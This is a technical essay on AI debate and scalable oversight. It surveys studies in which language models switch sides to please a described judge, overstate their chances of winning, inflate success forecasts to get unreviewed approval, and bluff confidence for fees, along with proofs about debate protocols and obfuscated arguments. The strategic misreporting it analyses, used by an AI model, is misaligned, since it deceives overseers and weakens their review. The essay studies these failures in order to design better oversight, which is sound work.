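A model in a debate is rewarded for convincing a judge, so it can also misjudge its incentives by wrongly predicting what the judge will find convincing. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) tested how models choose a side when they know something about the judge.

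They asked four models for their opinions on 300 moral dilemmas and contested questions. They asked each question five times, then rephrased it, and kept the 145 questions that every model answered consistently. They treated these answers as the models' beliefs. Before a debate, they described a judge whose outlook conflicted with the model's belief and asked the model which side it would prefer to defend. In one case, the model put duty above retribution, so they described a vindictive judge who favoured vigilante justice.

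Carro and colleagues found that all four models frequently switched to the side the judge would like when given a description of the judge, and rarely switched without one. Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash switched more often when they had no opponent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 switched more often when they faced one.

The description was false. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was told to be objective and given no personality. All four debaters were more persuasive to this judge when they defended what they believed. When they argued without an opponent, they also won more often on the side they believed.

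The models' false belief came from what Carro and colleagues had told them. Given that information, choosing the side that the judge supposedly favoured was a reasonable way to win. The experiment shows that models adapt to the judge described to them, even at the expense of their own opinions, but not that they would form a false impression of a real judge on their own. Choosing a side to defend is also different from reporting a belief, since nobody had asked the debaters to pick the side they thought was right.

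The result still matters for the view that honest reports come from dispositions. These models repeatedly gave the same opinion when asked directly, but a sentence or two about the audience changed which opinion they argued for. A protocol that relies on a model's tendency to state its beliefs would have to keep the model from guessing which opinion the judge prefers.

Carro and colleagues also see support for the premise that lying is harder than refuting a lie, because the debaters argued less persuasively against their beliefs. But the debaters may have been more persuasive when defending their beliefs because the judge already agreed with them. In debates where both sides wrote at the same time, the judge chose the same answer in about 85 percent of the 24 verdicts on each question, on average, whichever models were arguing. The judge therefore seems to have had opinions of its own, and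 since language models often share opinions, a debater defending its own belief may often have been defending the judge's too. The same advantage would help a debater whose belief was false.

A separate comparison makes the premise look even weaker. GPT-5 compared single arguments that the same model had written for and against its own belief, and rated the arguments against the belief as clearer and more relevant. The questions had no agreed answers, so none of these results can show whether debate led the judge to the truth.

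### Expecting to win

Debaters may also misjudge their chances of winning, regardless of what they know about the judge. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) had ten models debate policy questions in pairs. After each of three speeches, each model privately rated its chance of winning from 0 to 100. Only one side can win, so the two ratings should average 50.

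Across 60 debates between different models, the average confidence rating was 72.9 percent after the opening speeches, which each side wrote without seeing the other's. It rose to 83.3 percent by the end. In 61.7 percent of these debates, both sides finished with a rating above 75 percent, although seeing the opponent's arguments should have made at least one of them less confident.

Prasad and Nguyen then had each model debate a copy of itself, which removes any reason to think the opponent is weaker. Average confidence still started at 64.1 percent and rose to 75.2 percent. When they also told the models that the odds were exactly even, it started at 50.0 percent and rose to 57.1 percent. So the models could use the correct odds when told them, but became overconfident as they argued. Human college debaters in an earlier study also overrated themselves at the start, putting their chances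 at 65 percent on average.

The ratings may not measure what the models believed. Prasad and Nguyen called them bets and encouraged the models to think of them as amounts of money, but an ordinary bet is not a proper scoring rule. Someone who thinks she has a 60 percent chance of winning an even-money bet, and wants the highest average return, should stake as much as she is allowed to. A model that treated the question as a real bet could therefore give a number far above its belief. In the even-odds condition, most models answered close to 50, as they would if they were reporting a probability, which is some evidence against this interpretation. But 50 would also be an acceptable stake for someone who expects to break even.

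If the ratings are real beliefs, the debaters overestimated their chances of winning. That alone doesn't mean they misjudged the incentive to be honest. The earlier debater wins 60 percent of the time with honest answers and 30 percent with lies. If it overestimates both chances by 20 percentage points, it still prefers honesty. If it believes it would win 80 percent of the time whatever it says, it sees no reason to be honest. Prasad and Nguyen assigned the sides and used policy questions, so their results can't show which kind of overconfidence these models have.

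Overconfidence would matter more directly in a protocol that allowed a debater to concede. Suppose a win adds 1 point, a loss subtracts 2, and conceding leaves the score unchanged. A debater with an even chance of winning loses half a point on average by continuing, so it should concede. If it estimates its chance at 72.9 percent, continuing appears to gain about 0.19 points on average, so it keeps arguing and the judge hears a confident defence of a position the debater should have conceded.

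## Telling a misread incentive from a real reason to misreport

The debater that should have conceded kept arguing because it had misjudged its chances. Another debater might give the judge the same speech because the protocol really does reward it for continuing to argue. In most of the auction and school-choice experiments, researchers could rule out a real incentive to misreport, because honesty was the best strategy under the rules they had written. An overseer of AI systems often can't rule it out, because she uses the report to make a decision in which the reporter has a stake.

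Suppose an AI coding agent believes its change to a program has a 60 percent chance of working, but reports 70 percent. The overseer scores the forecast for accuracy, but she also lets agents that report high confidence make their changes without review, and the agent's objective gives some weight to working unreviewed. The agent may have misunderstood how the forecast is scored, or it may have correctly worked out that overstating the chance would serve its objective better than reporting truthfully.

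### When confidence wins approval

Suppose the agent believes the probability of success is $p$ and reports $r$. It loses the Brier penalty and gains a bonus $B\,g(r)$, where $g(r)$ is the chance that a report of $r$ wins approval and $B$ is what approval is worth to it, in the same units as the penalty. Its expected payoff is

$$-p(1-p) - (r-p)^2 + B\,g(r)$$

Setting its derivative with respect to $r$ to zero gives $-2(r-p) + B\,g'(r) = 0$, so the best report is

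$$r = p + \frac{B\,g'(r)}{2}$$

Here $g'(r)$ is how fast the chance of approval rises with the report. The formula holds if the approval curve doesn't bend upwards too sharply and the report it gives lies between 0 and 1. If approval is worth 0.2 and the chance of getting it equals the report, then $B\,g' = 0.2$ and the best report is 0.1 above the belief. An agent whose belief is 0.6 therefore does best by reporting 0.7. Lying this way raises its expected Brier loss from 0.24 to 0.25 and its expected bonus from 0.12 to 0.14, for a net gain of 0.01.

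Even a tiny bonus of this kind makes some exaggeration worthwhile, because the accuracy penalty grows with the square of the error while the bonus grows in proportion to it. In the example, exaggerating by 0.01 raises the penalty by 0.0001 and the bonus by 0.002.

With a straight-line bonus, every agent exaggerates by the same amount, so an overseer who knows the bonus can subtract 0.1 from each report. This doesn't work for reports of 1.0, because every agent that believes 0.9 or more reports 1.0. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (Lovén, Do and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for the exaggeration that small bonuses cause and extends it to other proper scores. Under the logarithmic score, the same bonus would exaggerate reports by about 0.05 at a belief of 0.5 but by less than 0.02 at a belief of 0.9.

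The overseer can detect exaggeration by comparing many forecasts with their outcomes. By Lovén and colleagues' bound, about 600 forecasts are enough to detect an exaggeration of 0.1 with at most a 5 percent chance of error in either direction, and about 2,400 are enough for an exaggeration of 0.05. Even then, she would know only that the reports were too high. The record would look the same whether the agent had a real reason to exaggerate, had misread the score, or honestly believed 0.7 and was wrong.

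### What an overseer can still achieve

Lovén and Tarkoma ask which approval rule an overseer should choose if she knows about this conflict. She gains from approving changes whose chance of success is above some break-even point and loses from approving the rest. A straight-line rule can't separate the two groups, because it treats changes just above and just below that point almost the same. A rule that does separate them needs a jump or a bend. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that every such rule, including the one that is best for the overseer, gives some agents a reason to exaggerate.

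They also prove that the overseer can still make the right decisions. Suppose the break-even point is 0.4, approval is worth 0.09 to the agent, and the overseer approves every report of 0.7 or more. An agent whose belief is 0.4 would lose $(0.7-0.4)^2 = 0.09$ in accuracy by reporting 0.7, which is exactly the value of approval. Agents with lower beliefs would lose more than that, so they report honestly, as do agents with beliefs above 0.7. Agents with beliefs between 0.4 and 0.7 all report 0.7. The overseer therefore approves every change above the break-even point and none below it, although many of the reports are false.

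In general, the bar under the Brier score is the break-even point plus the square root of what approval is worth, regardless of how common good changes are. The bar doesn't have to be sharp. The overseer gets the same decisions if the chance of approval rises as $(r-0.4)^2/0.09$ between 0.4 and 0.7 and stays at 1 above 0.7.

The result assumes that the overseer commits to the rule first and knows how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy. It also assumes that the agent knows its true chance of success and chooses its best report in a single decision. Approval can't be worth too much to the agent, either. Exaggerating from 0.4 to 1.0 lowers its expected accuracy score by 0.36, so if approval is worth more than that, even an approval threshold of 1.0 lets some bad changes through. The scheme suits only an overseer who needs a yes-or-no answer. A clinician who reads an AI system's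 risk estimate needs the number itself, and the scheme makes that number less accurate.

*The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* studies a similar problem but also lets the agent choose its action. An overseer might want an agent to choose the most useful action, report its true chance of success and always work without asking permission. Suppose the most useful fix for a bug has a 60 percent chance of working, but the agent must report at least 80 percent to go ahead. The agent can report 60 percent and be turned down, claim 80 percent and go ahead, or choose a smaller fix and honestly report its 85 percent chance of working. Lovén and colleagues prove that no agent can meet all three aims if some of the most useful actions fall below the approval threshold.

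The proof is short, because an honest report of 60 percent doesn't clear a bar of 80. The theorem is about what is possible, so it holds whatever the agent perceives. It doesn't predict which aim the agent will give up, because that depends on the incentive. With a sharp bar, the agent gains by exaggerating if approval is worth more than the squared distance from its belief to the bar, here 0.04.

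The theorem also requires the report to be accurate for each task. An agent with a 90 percent chance of success on half its tasks and a 70 percent chance on the rest could report 80 percent every time. It would meet the threshold on every task, and it would pass a standard calibration check because its overall success rate would be 80 percent.

Lovén and colleagues derive the same formula for the bar, but only when approval is worth the same on every task. With the bar at 0.7, an agent that values approval at 0.16 starts to exaggerate once its belief exceeds 0.3, while one that values it at 0.04 starts only above 0.5. A single bar may therefore not suit both agents.

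They also recommend the Brier score over its rivals, citing a result from Lovén and Tarkoma that smooth approval rules leave the overseer worse off under other scores. The current version of Lovén and Tarkoma's paper contradicts that result, since smooth rules can come as close as she likes to perfect decisions under every score it considers. The Brier score does allow a gentler rise in approval. In the example with a break-even point of 0.4 and a bar of 0.7, the logarithmic score needs a rise 11.6 percent steeper than the Brier score does.

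If the overseer wants honest reports as well as good decisions, Lovén and colleagues suggest having a separate critic make the forecast and rewarding it only for accuracy. The critic has no stake in approval, so honesty is its best strategy. But it has to know as much about the agent's chances as the agent does, and small errors in its forecasts will let through some changes that it should have stopped.

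### Aiming at the wrong bar

Lovén and Tarkoma's scheme relies on the agent exaggerating by exactly the right amount, so a mistake about the approval bar can change the outcome. Suppose the bar is at 0.7 and the agent thinks it is at 0.69. If the agent believes its chance is anywhere from 0.4 to 0.69, it exaggerates to 0.69 and the overseer turns it down. She therefore rejects every change between 0.4 and 0.7, all of which she wanted to approve. If the agent instead thinks the bar is at 0.75, it overshoots and she approves the change. She then loses only the changes between 0.4 and 0.45, where the agent reports honestly because exaggerating to 0.75 would lose it more than it gains from approval.

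The table shows the losses if beliefs are spread evenly from 0 to 1, as shares of what the overseer would gain from making perfect decisions instead of approving nothing. The gradual rule is the curve that rises between 0.4 and 0.7.

| Where the agent thinks the bar is | Loss with a sharp bar at 0.7 | Loss with the gradual rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 25% | 7% |
| 0.69 | 25% | 2% |
| 0.70 | 0% | 0% |
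| 0.75 | 0.7% | 0.7% |

The sharp bar therefore fails with even a slight underestimate. The gradual rule does much better, since a report of 0.69 still wins approval 93 percent of the time. Lovén and Tarkoma present the two rules as equivalent, which is true for agents that see the rule correctly, but an overseer who doubts that her agents do should choose the gradual one. She could also announce a bar of 0.70 and quietly approve reports of 0.65 or higher. She would lose only 0.7 percent if agents discovered the real bar, but her announcement would be false.

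An agent is unlikely to misread a numerical threshold stated in its instructions. Misreading is more likely when a human reviewer or a trained reward model decides what to approve, because the agent has to infer an unstated threshold from past approvals.

An overseer who knows what the agent believed can find evidence of the mistake in its report. Under a sharp bar at 0.7, an exaggerated report that falls short of 0.7 loses accuracy and gains nothing, which suggests that the agent misjudged the bar. An exaggeration to exactly 0.7 suggests that the agent judged it correctly.

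### A model that bluffs too little

An accuracy penalty limits how far these agents exaggerate. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) studies an agent that faces no such penalty. A user can do a task herself or pay the agent a fee to try it. The agent keeps the fee even if it fails. It knows whether the task is easy or hard for it, and reports high or low confidence. Some agents are always honest and others maximise their fees, and the user doesn't know which kind she has or how able it is. A second round gives the fee-maximising agent a reason to protect its reputation.

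Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is not an equilibrium of this two-round game. If the user expected every agent to be honest, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck. The agent would then bluff on a hard task, because bluffing would not harm its reputation.

How much the agent should bluff depends on what it would lose if it failed. Suppose it has a 15 percent chance of success on a hard task, and one failure would end the user's trust. A bluff earns the current fee but has an 85 percent chance of losing the next one. The agent therefore gains by bluffing on every hard task if it values the current fee at more than 85 percent of the next. If its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it should always bluff.

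Arghal and colleagues then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success on each task, so a mistaken view of its own ability couldn't explain a false report. They created 100 situations by varying the user's beliefs about the agent and the weight on the current fee. On average, the model claimed high confidence on 56 percent of the hard tasks, even though they had told it that it would probably fail. It did so on 98 percent of the easy tasks.

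Much of this bluffing responded to a real incentive. Arghal and colleagues also asked the model what it expected to earn from each report. When it expected one report to earn more than the other, it chose that report 95 percent of the time.

But the model underestimated what a bluff would earn and how well its reputation would hold up. When the user was certain to delegate after a high report, the model's answers implied only a 68 percent chance of delegation. When its next fee was guaranteed, it expected to receive less than half of it. Where the only equilibrium strategy was to bluff on every hard task, it bluffed on 72 percent of them.

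So the incentive made the model lie, but some of its reports were honest only because it misperceived that incentive. An overseer who explained the game to it more clearly would probably get more false reports. The reverse is true in a second-price auction, where a bidder who understands the rules better has less reason to misreport.

Real incentives can't account for all the bluffing. In 36 of the 100 situations, no report could affect the agent's pay. The model bluffed on at least half of the hard tasks in 75 situations, so at least 11 of those were among the 36. A model that saw its incentives correctly would have had no reason there either to bluff or to be honest. The model may have wrongly expected bluffing to help, or it may have bluffed out of habit.

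Arghal and colleagues also tried multiple-choice mathematics questions, where the model had to judge its own chances of being right. When they asked for its confidence directly, the model reported 82 percent on average and answered 73 percent of the questions correctly. Inside the game, the gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 10 percentage points to 19. The reports also became less informative, because the model's average confidence was only 14 points higher when it was right than when it was wrong, compared with 29 points when asked directly.

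Bluffing does more harm here than under a well-placed bar because of this loss of information. In Lovén and Tarkoma's scheme, the accuracy penalty stops agents with poor chances from imitating those with good ones, but in the Confidence Game a high report can come from an easy task or a hard one. Arghal and colleagues put the model's measured behaviour into their theoretical game and calculated that a user who takes its reports at face value loses 68 percent of what she would have gained from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the model bluffed would recover less than a third of that loss.

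### Four tests

An overseer has to know that a report is false before she can find out why. The simplest way is to tell the agent the odds, as Danz and colleagues did with their urns and Arghal and colleagues did in the first part of their experiment. Suppose she tells the coding agent that its change has a 60 percent chance of working, and it reports 70 percent. She knows how she scores accuracy but not what approval is worth to the agent. The table shows what she should see in each of four tests under three explanations for the false report.

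| Test | Approval is worth something to it | It misreads the accuracy score | It exaggerates from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe the same rules differently | Stays at 0.7 | Moves towards 0.6 if the new description corrects it | Stays at 0.7 |
| Ask what accuracy penalty each report would bring | Right answers | Wrong answers | Possibly right answers |
| Offer an option that is worse whatever happens | Refuses it | May take it | May take it |
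| Stop the report from affecting approval | Drops to 0.6 | Stays at 0.7 | Stays at 0.7 |

An overseer can test for a misread incentive by changing only the description of the rules, as Martin and Muñoz-Rodriguez did with people who set their asking prices too high. If the reports change while the payments stay the same, the agent's reading of the rules must matter. The overseer can't assume that the new reading is better, though, since a menu description made Claude Sonnet 5's auction bids much worse. She also has to avoid hinting at the answer she wants. If the reports don't change, the agent may have understood both descriptions or misread them in the same way.

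Asking an agent to predict its penalties can show how it has misread the incentive. In the example, the expected penalty is 0.24 for reporting 0.6 and 0.25 for reporting 0.7. An agent that says the penalty for 0.7 is smaller has misread the score. If it gets both right and still reports 0.7, it has some other reason. Arghal and colleagues ran this kind of test by asking about expected payoffs, and without those questions the model's restraint might have been mistaken for honesty. However, an agent can misreport its predictions too. A model may state expectations that justify a choice it has already made, so it is safer to ask for the predictions in a separate conversation.

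An overseer can test whether an agent misreads its incentives by offering a dominated option, which no belief about the odds or attitude to risk can justify choosing. For example, the overseer might let the agent label its forecast "priority" for a charge of 0.02, when the rules make clear that the label affects neither the score nor approval. An agent that pays for the label has misread the rules or is acting on what such labels usually mean. The Israeli applicants who ranked a place without a scholarship above the same place with one failed a natural version of this test. Arghal and colleagues could create a similar test by charging the model a small amount for high reports in the 36 situations where reports had no effect on its pay. Refusing a dominated option proves less, because an agent can avoid an obviously bad choice and still misread the rest of the protocol.

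In the last test, the overseer decides approvals at random, so the agent's report can affect only its reward for accuracy, not whether it gets the bonus. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that this restores honesty but makes the report useless for screening. The overseer could therefore do it only on a random sample of tasks and tell the agent beforehand which ones they are. If the report drops to 0.6 on those tasks, the agent was exaggerating to get approval.

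Arghal and colleagues' mathematics questions come close to this test. About half of the model's overconfidence appeared without the game, so the game's incentives can't have caused that half. The other half appeared only inside the game, but the game also changed the prompt in ways unrelated to the fee. A cleaner comparison would keep the whole description and set the fee to zero.

The overseer can also reverse the bonus, as Guillen and Veszteg did with school lists. If low reports now win approval at the rate high reports did before, an agent whose belief is 0.6 should report 0.5. An agent that follows the incentive will move from 0.7 to 0.5, while one that exaggerates from habit will stay at 0.7 and be worse off.

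## How much error by the debaters the debate guarantees allow

In a debate, the opponent is supposed to expose a false claim, so the overseer shouldn't need to know why the debater made it. The theorems that support this assume that the debaters play perfectly or almost perfectly. A debater that misperceives its incentives may not play that well, so it matters how much error each theorem allows and what can go wrong when the error is larger.

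A protocol can fail by accepting a false claim, which makes it less safe, or by rejecting a true one, which makes it less useful. Irving and colleagues consider the first failure worse: "Honest ignorance is fine; successful lies could be disastrous."

### Perfect play

The best-known result about debate concerns a judge who can do only a modest amount of checking. Formally, her working time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If Alice makes one statement $x$ about a question $q$ and Bob makes one reply $y$, Alice can win with perfect play exactly when

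$$\exists x\, \forall y : H(q, x, y) = 1$$

Here $H$ is the judge's verdict, and 1 means that Alice wins. The formula means that Alice has a statement that wins against every possible reply. Each further round adds another "there is" or "for all". Irving and colleagues show that perfect play settles every problem in PSPACE if the number of rounds can grow with the length of the question. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. One such problem is determining who wins a turn-limited game of Go from a given position, for which the judge only has to check the rules and count the score.

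The formula assumes that Bob gives the best possible reply, but the judge sees only the reply he actually gives. In the debate about the number of primes below a million, Bob must identify a false count about twenty times in a row. If he has an independent 2 percent chance of choosing wrongly each time, he succeeds in only 67 percent of debates, so a judge who relied on the verdicts would accept about a third of Alice's false totals. Honesty is still her better strategy, because a true total wins whenever she makes no mistakes herself.

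Irving and colleagues acknowledge that no practical system will play perfectly. They hope that debaters who play almost perfectly will still try to be honest and miss only an occasional argument, but they call this "far from a solid argument".

An honest mistake can give a debater a reason to mislead. If Alice makes a mistake that Bob can refute, and only winning counts, she does best to try anything that might still win, including a misleading argument. Irving and colleagues suggest graded scores, so that such a gamble can lower her average score. They also suggest using a different agent for each step, so that the agent who speaks seventh has no reason to defend a mistake by the agent who spoke second.

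### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob can also lose without misunderstanding anything. In 2020 Beth Barnes described the obfuscated arguments problem, which had appeared in her experiments with human debaters. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate it with an example in which Alice claims that a number $N$ is prime, when it is actually the product of two very large primes. Both debaters can use a quick test to learn that she is wrong, but the test doesn't give them the factors, and nobody knows a fast way to find them.

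Alice divides the numbers from 2 up to the square root of $N$ into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor of $N$. Exactly one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which. Bob guesses a range, Alice divides it into ten again, and they repeat this for five rounds. Bob picks the range that contains the factor every time in only one debate in 100,000.

Bob knows the rules and knows that Alice is lying, and the judge is fair. He still loses, so the judge accepts a false claim and the protocol really does reward Alice for lying. The judge can't fix this by distrusting every long argument in which Bob can't point to a mistake. She would then reject true claims too, because honest arguments can also be long and a dishonest Bob can always say that there must be a mistake somewhere.

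*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* describes a possible remedy, in which Bob may challenge Alice to solve related problems whose answers he has secretly planted. In the factoring example, he could multiply two primes he chose and ask her which range contains the smaller one. If she can't answer, the judge has little reason to believe her claims about $N$. The essay presents this remedy as a hope that succeeds in some cases and fails in others.

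### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* avoids obfuscation by making Alice write out every step of her argument in a form that a human could check. Bob names a step he thinks is wrong, and the judge checks only that one. Because each step can be checked by itself, Bob can find a mistake by checking them in order. If the argument has $T$ steps, the honest debater needs only slightly more than $T$ steps of work, even against a liar with unlimited computing power.

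The drawback is the length of the argument. A model may have learned shortcuts that solve a problem quickly but no human can judge. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* considers a case in which an argument that humans can check has as many steps as a language model's training dataset has entries. Alice could then know the right answer but be unable to defend it.

The protocol also requires a very accurate understanding of the judge. Human raters often disagree, so in the version that allows for this, Alice has to predict at each step how likely a rater is to answer yes. In the paper's example, she reviews studies of caffeine and learning and excludes one because she predicts that three quarters of raters would find a clear flaw in it. If Bob challenges her, the judge asks raters and compares their answers with her prediction.

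Alice has to be precise because errors of about $1/T$ at each of $T$ steps can add up to a wrong conclusion. The permitted error depends on a number $K$, which limits how much the conclusion can change when the raters' answers change. If $K$ is 1, the protocol as printed allows an error of 1/600. An honest Alice who predicts 75 percent when the true figure is 76 percent will therefore lose if Bob challenges her, even if her conclusion is right. The judge needs about 20 million answers from raters to check a prediction this precisely, though that number doesn't grow with the length of the argument. A computer-checked version of the proof uses different constants.

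The paper leaves open whether the protocol could work for debaters who understand human judgement only approximately, and what happens when the judge answers some questions incorrectly.

### Prover-estimator debate

The newer protocol by Brown-Cohen and colleagues lets the debaters explore a long argument without writing it all out, and Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. In the version of July 2026, a debate proceeds as follows:

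1. Alice answers a question yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the true answer is yes.
2. A computer draws yes or no at random using Bob's probability. If the draw matches Alice's answer, she earns a small reward.
3. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns a probability to every combination of true and false among them.
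4. The computer draws one of these combinations and works out whether it would make the original claim true. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier probability in the direction she named, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
5. Alice chooses a subclaim to examine next, and they repeat steps 3 and 4 with Bob's probability for that subclaim. At the lowest level, a human judge decides whether the claim is true.

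Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Suppose Bob assigns a claim a 30 percent probability, but his probabilities for the subclaims imply 90 percent. If Alice said that 30 percent was too low, she gains 0.6 of that round's stake on average. The stakes rise each round so that an honest Alice who catches such an inconsistency late can recover what she lost earlier.

This changes what happens when Alice claims that $N$ is prime. Bob gives her claim a probability of zero. When she lists her ten ranges, he says that exactly one contains a factor and that each is equally likely to be the one. His numbers are consistent, so she gains nothing from the comparison. She then picks a range, which Bob considers 90 percent likely to contain no factor. She doesn't know which range contains a factor either, so if she says 90 percent is too low, she gains 0.1 of the stake nine times in ten and loses 0.9 of it once,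 for an average of zero.

### Completeness, soundness and stability

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two main properties, completeness and soundness. Completeness means that an honest Alice can earn a certain minimum reward whatever Bob does, provided she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable. Soundness means that whatever strategy Alice chooses, Bob has one that keeps her average reward close to that minimum multiplied by the share of questions she answers correctly, and so close to zero if she always lies.

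An argument is stable if small doubts about its parts lead to only limited doubt about its conclusion. Let $z$ be the correct answers to the subclaims, $z'$ a set of answers that may contain errors, and $M$ the rule for combining them. The argument is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\epsilon > 0$,

$$\Pr[z'_i \neq z_i] \leq \epsilon \text{ for every } i \quad \text{implies} \quad \Pr[M(z') \neq M(z)] \leq \rho\,\epsilon$$

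Suppose 20 out of 30 studies find that a drug works. At least five of the 20 would have to be wrong to remove the majority, so $\rho$ is 4. If each of the 20 has a 2 percent chance of being wrong, the chance of losing the majority is at most 8 percent. A proof with ten steps that must all be correct is less stable. A different step could fail each time, so the conclusion could be wrong ten times as often as any single step, and $\rho$ is 10.

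An earlier preprint mistakenly defined stability by limiting changes in conditional probabilities (the chance that one subclaim is false given the answers to others). The July 2026 version instead limits changes in each subclaim's overall probability. The two definitions can differ greatly when errors occur together. Suppose five studies used the same faulty equipment, so that either all five are wrong or none is. Each has a small overall chance of being wrong, but if one is wrong, the others certainly are too. The new definition treats the possibility that all five are wrong as a small change in each probability, so the conclusion must withstand it.

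Without stability, a dishonest Bob could use the same strategy that protects an honest one. Alice might offer a correct proof with ten necessary steps, and Bob could claim that exactly one is wrong but that he doesn't know which. He would be completely wrong about the conclusion, but his probability for each step would be off by only 10 percentage points. If the stakes didn't grow enough to penalize those small errors heavily, he could beat her.

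The protocol deals with this by rejecting arguments that aren't stable enough. Soundness doesn't depend on stability, so an honest Bob can still defeat false claims. But Alice may be unable to win with a true claim if none of her arguments for it is stable enough. She is also limited in how many subclaims she can use per round, because the bound on Bob's computation grows about eightfold with each additional one.

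Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) presented the earlier version to other researchers in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, and Barnes replied that it didn't solve her original examples. She had always seen obfuscation as a problem of completeness, since a judge can be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but the hard part is accepting the honest ones. Her objection still applies to the corrected version when an honest argument depends on every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that software could check mathematical proofs of this kind, leaving debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence. That would help in mathematics, but a long legal or engineering argument can also depend on every step.

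### How close to the best strategy

The main theorem on incentives uses a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. Here Alice commits first. In an $\alpha$-approximate equilibrium, Bob's reward is within $\alpha$ of the best he could get against her strategy, and Alice's is within $\alpha$ of the best she could get, given how Bob would respond. If the debate has depth $d$ and

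$$\alpha < \frac{\epsilon}{\rho^{d+1}}$$

then Alice answers more than $1 - 5\epsilon$ of the questions correctly in every such equilibrium. The table shows how large $\alpha$ can be if the overseer wants more than 95 percent of the answers to be correct, so that $\epsilon$ is 0.01.

| Stability $\rho$ | Depth $d$ | Alice's guaranteed reward for honesty | Upper limit on $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|---|
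| 2 | 3 | 0.0625 | 0.000625 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.0156 | 0.000156 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.00049 | 0.0000049 |
| 4 | 5 | 0.00024 | 0.0000024 |

Each additional round divides the permitted shortfall by $\rho$. The permitted shortfall is always 1 percent of the reward that honesty guarantees Alice, but that reward is small compared with the amount she can win or lose in the last round, which is up to 1.

The proof also shows how the guarantee weakens if the debaters miss this target. With the other conditions unchanged, the share of wrong answers is at most

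$$3\epsilon + 2\alpha\rho^{d+1}$$

For $\rho = 2$ and $d = 5$, a shortfall of 0.001 raises this limit to about 16 percent. At a shortfall of 0.0076, the limit reaches 100 percent and the theorem guarantees nothing. The debaters might still be honest, but an overseer would need other evidence of their honesty.

The theorem allows just as little ignorance. In the same example, Alice must be able to answer a question and all its subclaims correctly in all but one of every 6,400 cases, and her arguments must be stable equally often. If an argument has 32 basic subclaims and her mistakes are independent, she can get each subclaim wrong only about five times in a million.

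### Whose mistake it is

The effect of a misperception depends on which debater has it. Suppose $\rho$ is 2 and $d$ is 5, and Alice wrongly believes that lying will increase her reward. If Bob responds well, she receives almost nothing instead of the 0.0156 she could have received by answering honestly. Her answers are false, but the overseer can tell from her low average reward not to use them, so it loses a useful system without having to accept false answers. However, Alice's loss is small on the scale of the final round, so she may be slow to notice her mistake, like the bidder who shades her bid.

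A mistaken Bob is more dangerous. Suppose he believes Alice's false answers at first but then judges the subclaims correctly. Alice collects the initial reward of 1/64 because Bob agreed with her. She then says his probability was too high, and she collects another 1/32 when his own estimates for the subclaims confirm it. By lying and then exposing his mistake, she earns three times what she would get for a true answer against an honest Bob. She understands her incentives perfectly, and the overseer would not be able to tell from her high average reward that the answers were false.

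Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's, so he can also fail by preparing for a strategy she doesn't use. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* describes a newer protocol that removes this dependence by making honest play a dominant strategy for each debater. This guarantee holds for every question, whereas the earlier one covers all but a small share. A false belief about the opponent then gives neither debater a reason to lie, although either could still misread the rules or fail to work out a correct answer.

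This stronger guarantee requires more human judgement. To have a reasonable chance of finding a flawed subclaim, the protocol must ask the judge on the order of $\rho^d$ questions, which is about 1,000 if $\rho$ is 4 and $d$ is 5. The paper proves that no protocol can do substantially better if it can learn about human judgement only by asking for verdicts.

The judge can misunderstand the rules too. In Irving and colleagues' version of debate, a debater can win by refuting one of the opponent's points. They worry that a judge might see Alice refute Bob's weaker point and still side with Bob because his other point was moving. If judges do this, debaters have a reason to add emotional arguments, and a debater who expects the official rule to apply will be wrong about which arguments win.

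A judge can also apply the rules correctly and be wrong about the facts. Irving and colleagues tested debate using a computer program as the judge, which had to recognise a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. The program was right 59.4 percent of the time when the pixels were random. Its accuracy rose to 88.9 percent in debates where an honest player and a liar each named a digit and took turns revealing pixels. Both players could search thousands of possible continuations using the judge itself, so they could predict very well what would persuade it, but the liar still won on about one image in nine.

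The judge's ordinary mistakes were spread fairly widely across the digits, but successful lies were concentrated on 8 and 9. For example, the liar could often pass off a 5 as an 8. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let players reveal only bright pixels, since a dark pixel in the right place would have proved that the digit wasn't an 8. Even so, the result shows that a judge's average error rate can be misleading when a debater chooses what the judge sees.

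The theorems for prover-estimator debate don't protect against such mistakes, because they assume the judge's verdicts on the lowest-level claims are correct. In the discussion of Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Charlie Steiner asked what would happen if people always found claims with a negative tone improbable. Alice could then choose subclaims on which human judgements contradict each other, and Bob would lose either by disagreeing with the judge or by being inconsistent. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a serious problem. He described debate as a faster way to evaluate a very large human-judged computation, which bias can make unsafe even if the debaters make no mistakes.

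### Errors that add up and errors that agree

Recursive oversight without an opponent has to rely on many answers at once. Suppose a system splits a question in two, then splits each half again, until after five rounds it has 32 small questions. If it gets each one wrong 2 percent of the time, independently, the chance that all 32 answers are right is

$$0.98^{32} \approx 0.52$$

A debate follows only one path through the same tree. With the same 2 percent error rate at each of five steps, the chance of making no mistake is $0.98^5$, or about 90 percent. This large advantage depends on the debaters knowing which path to follow, which obfuscation is designed to prevent.

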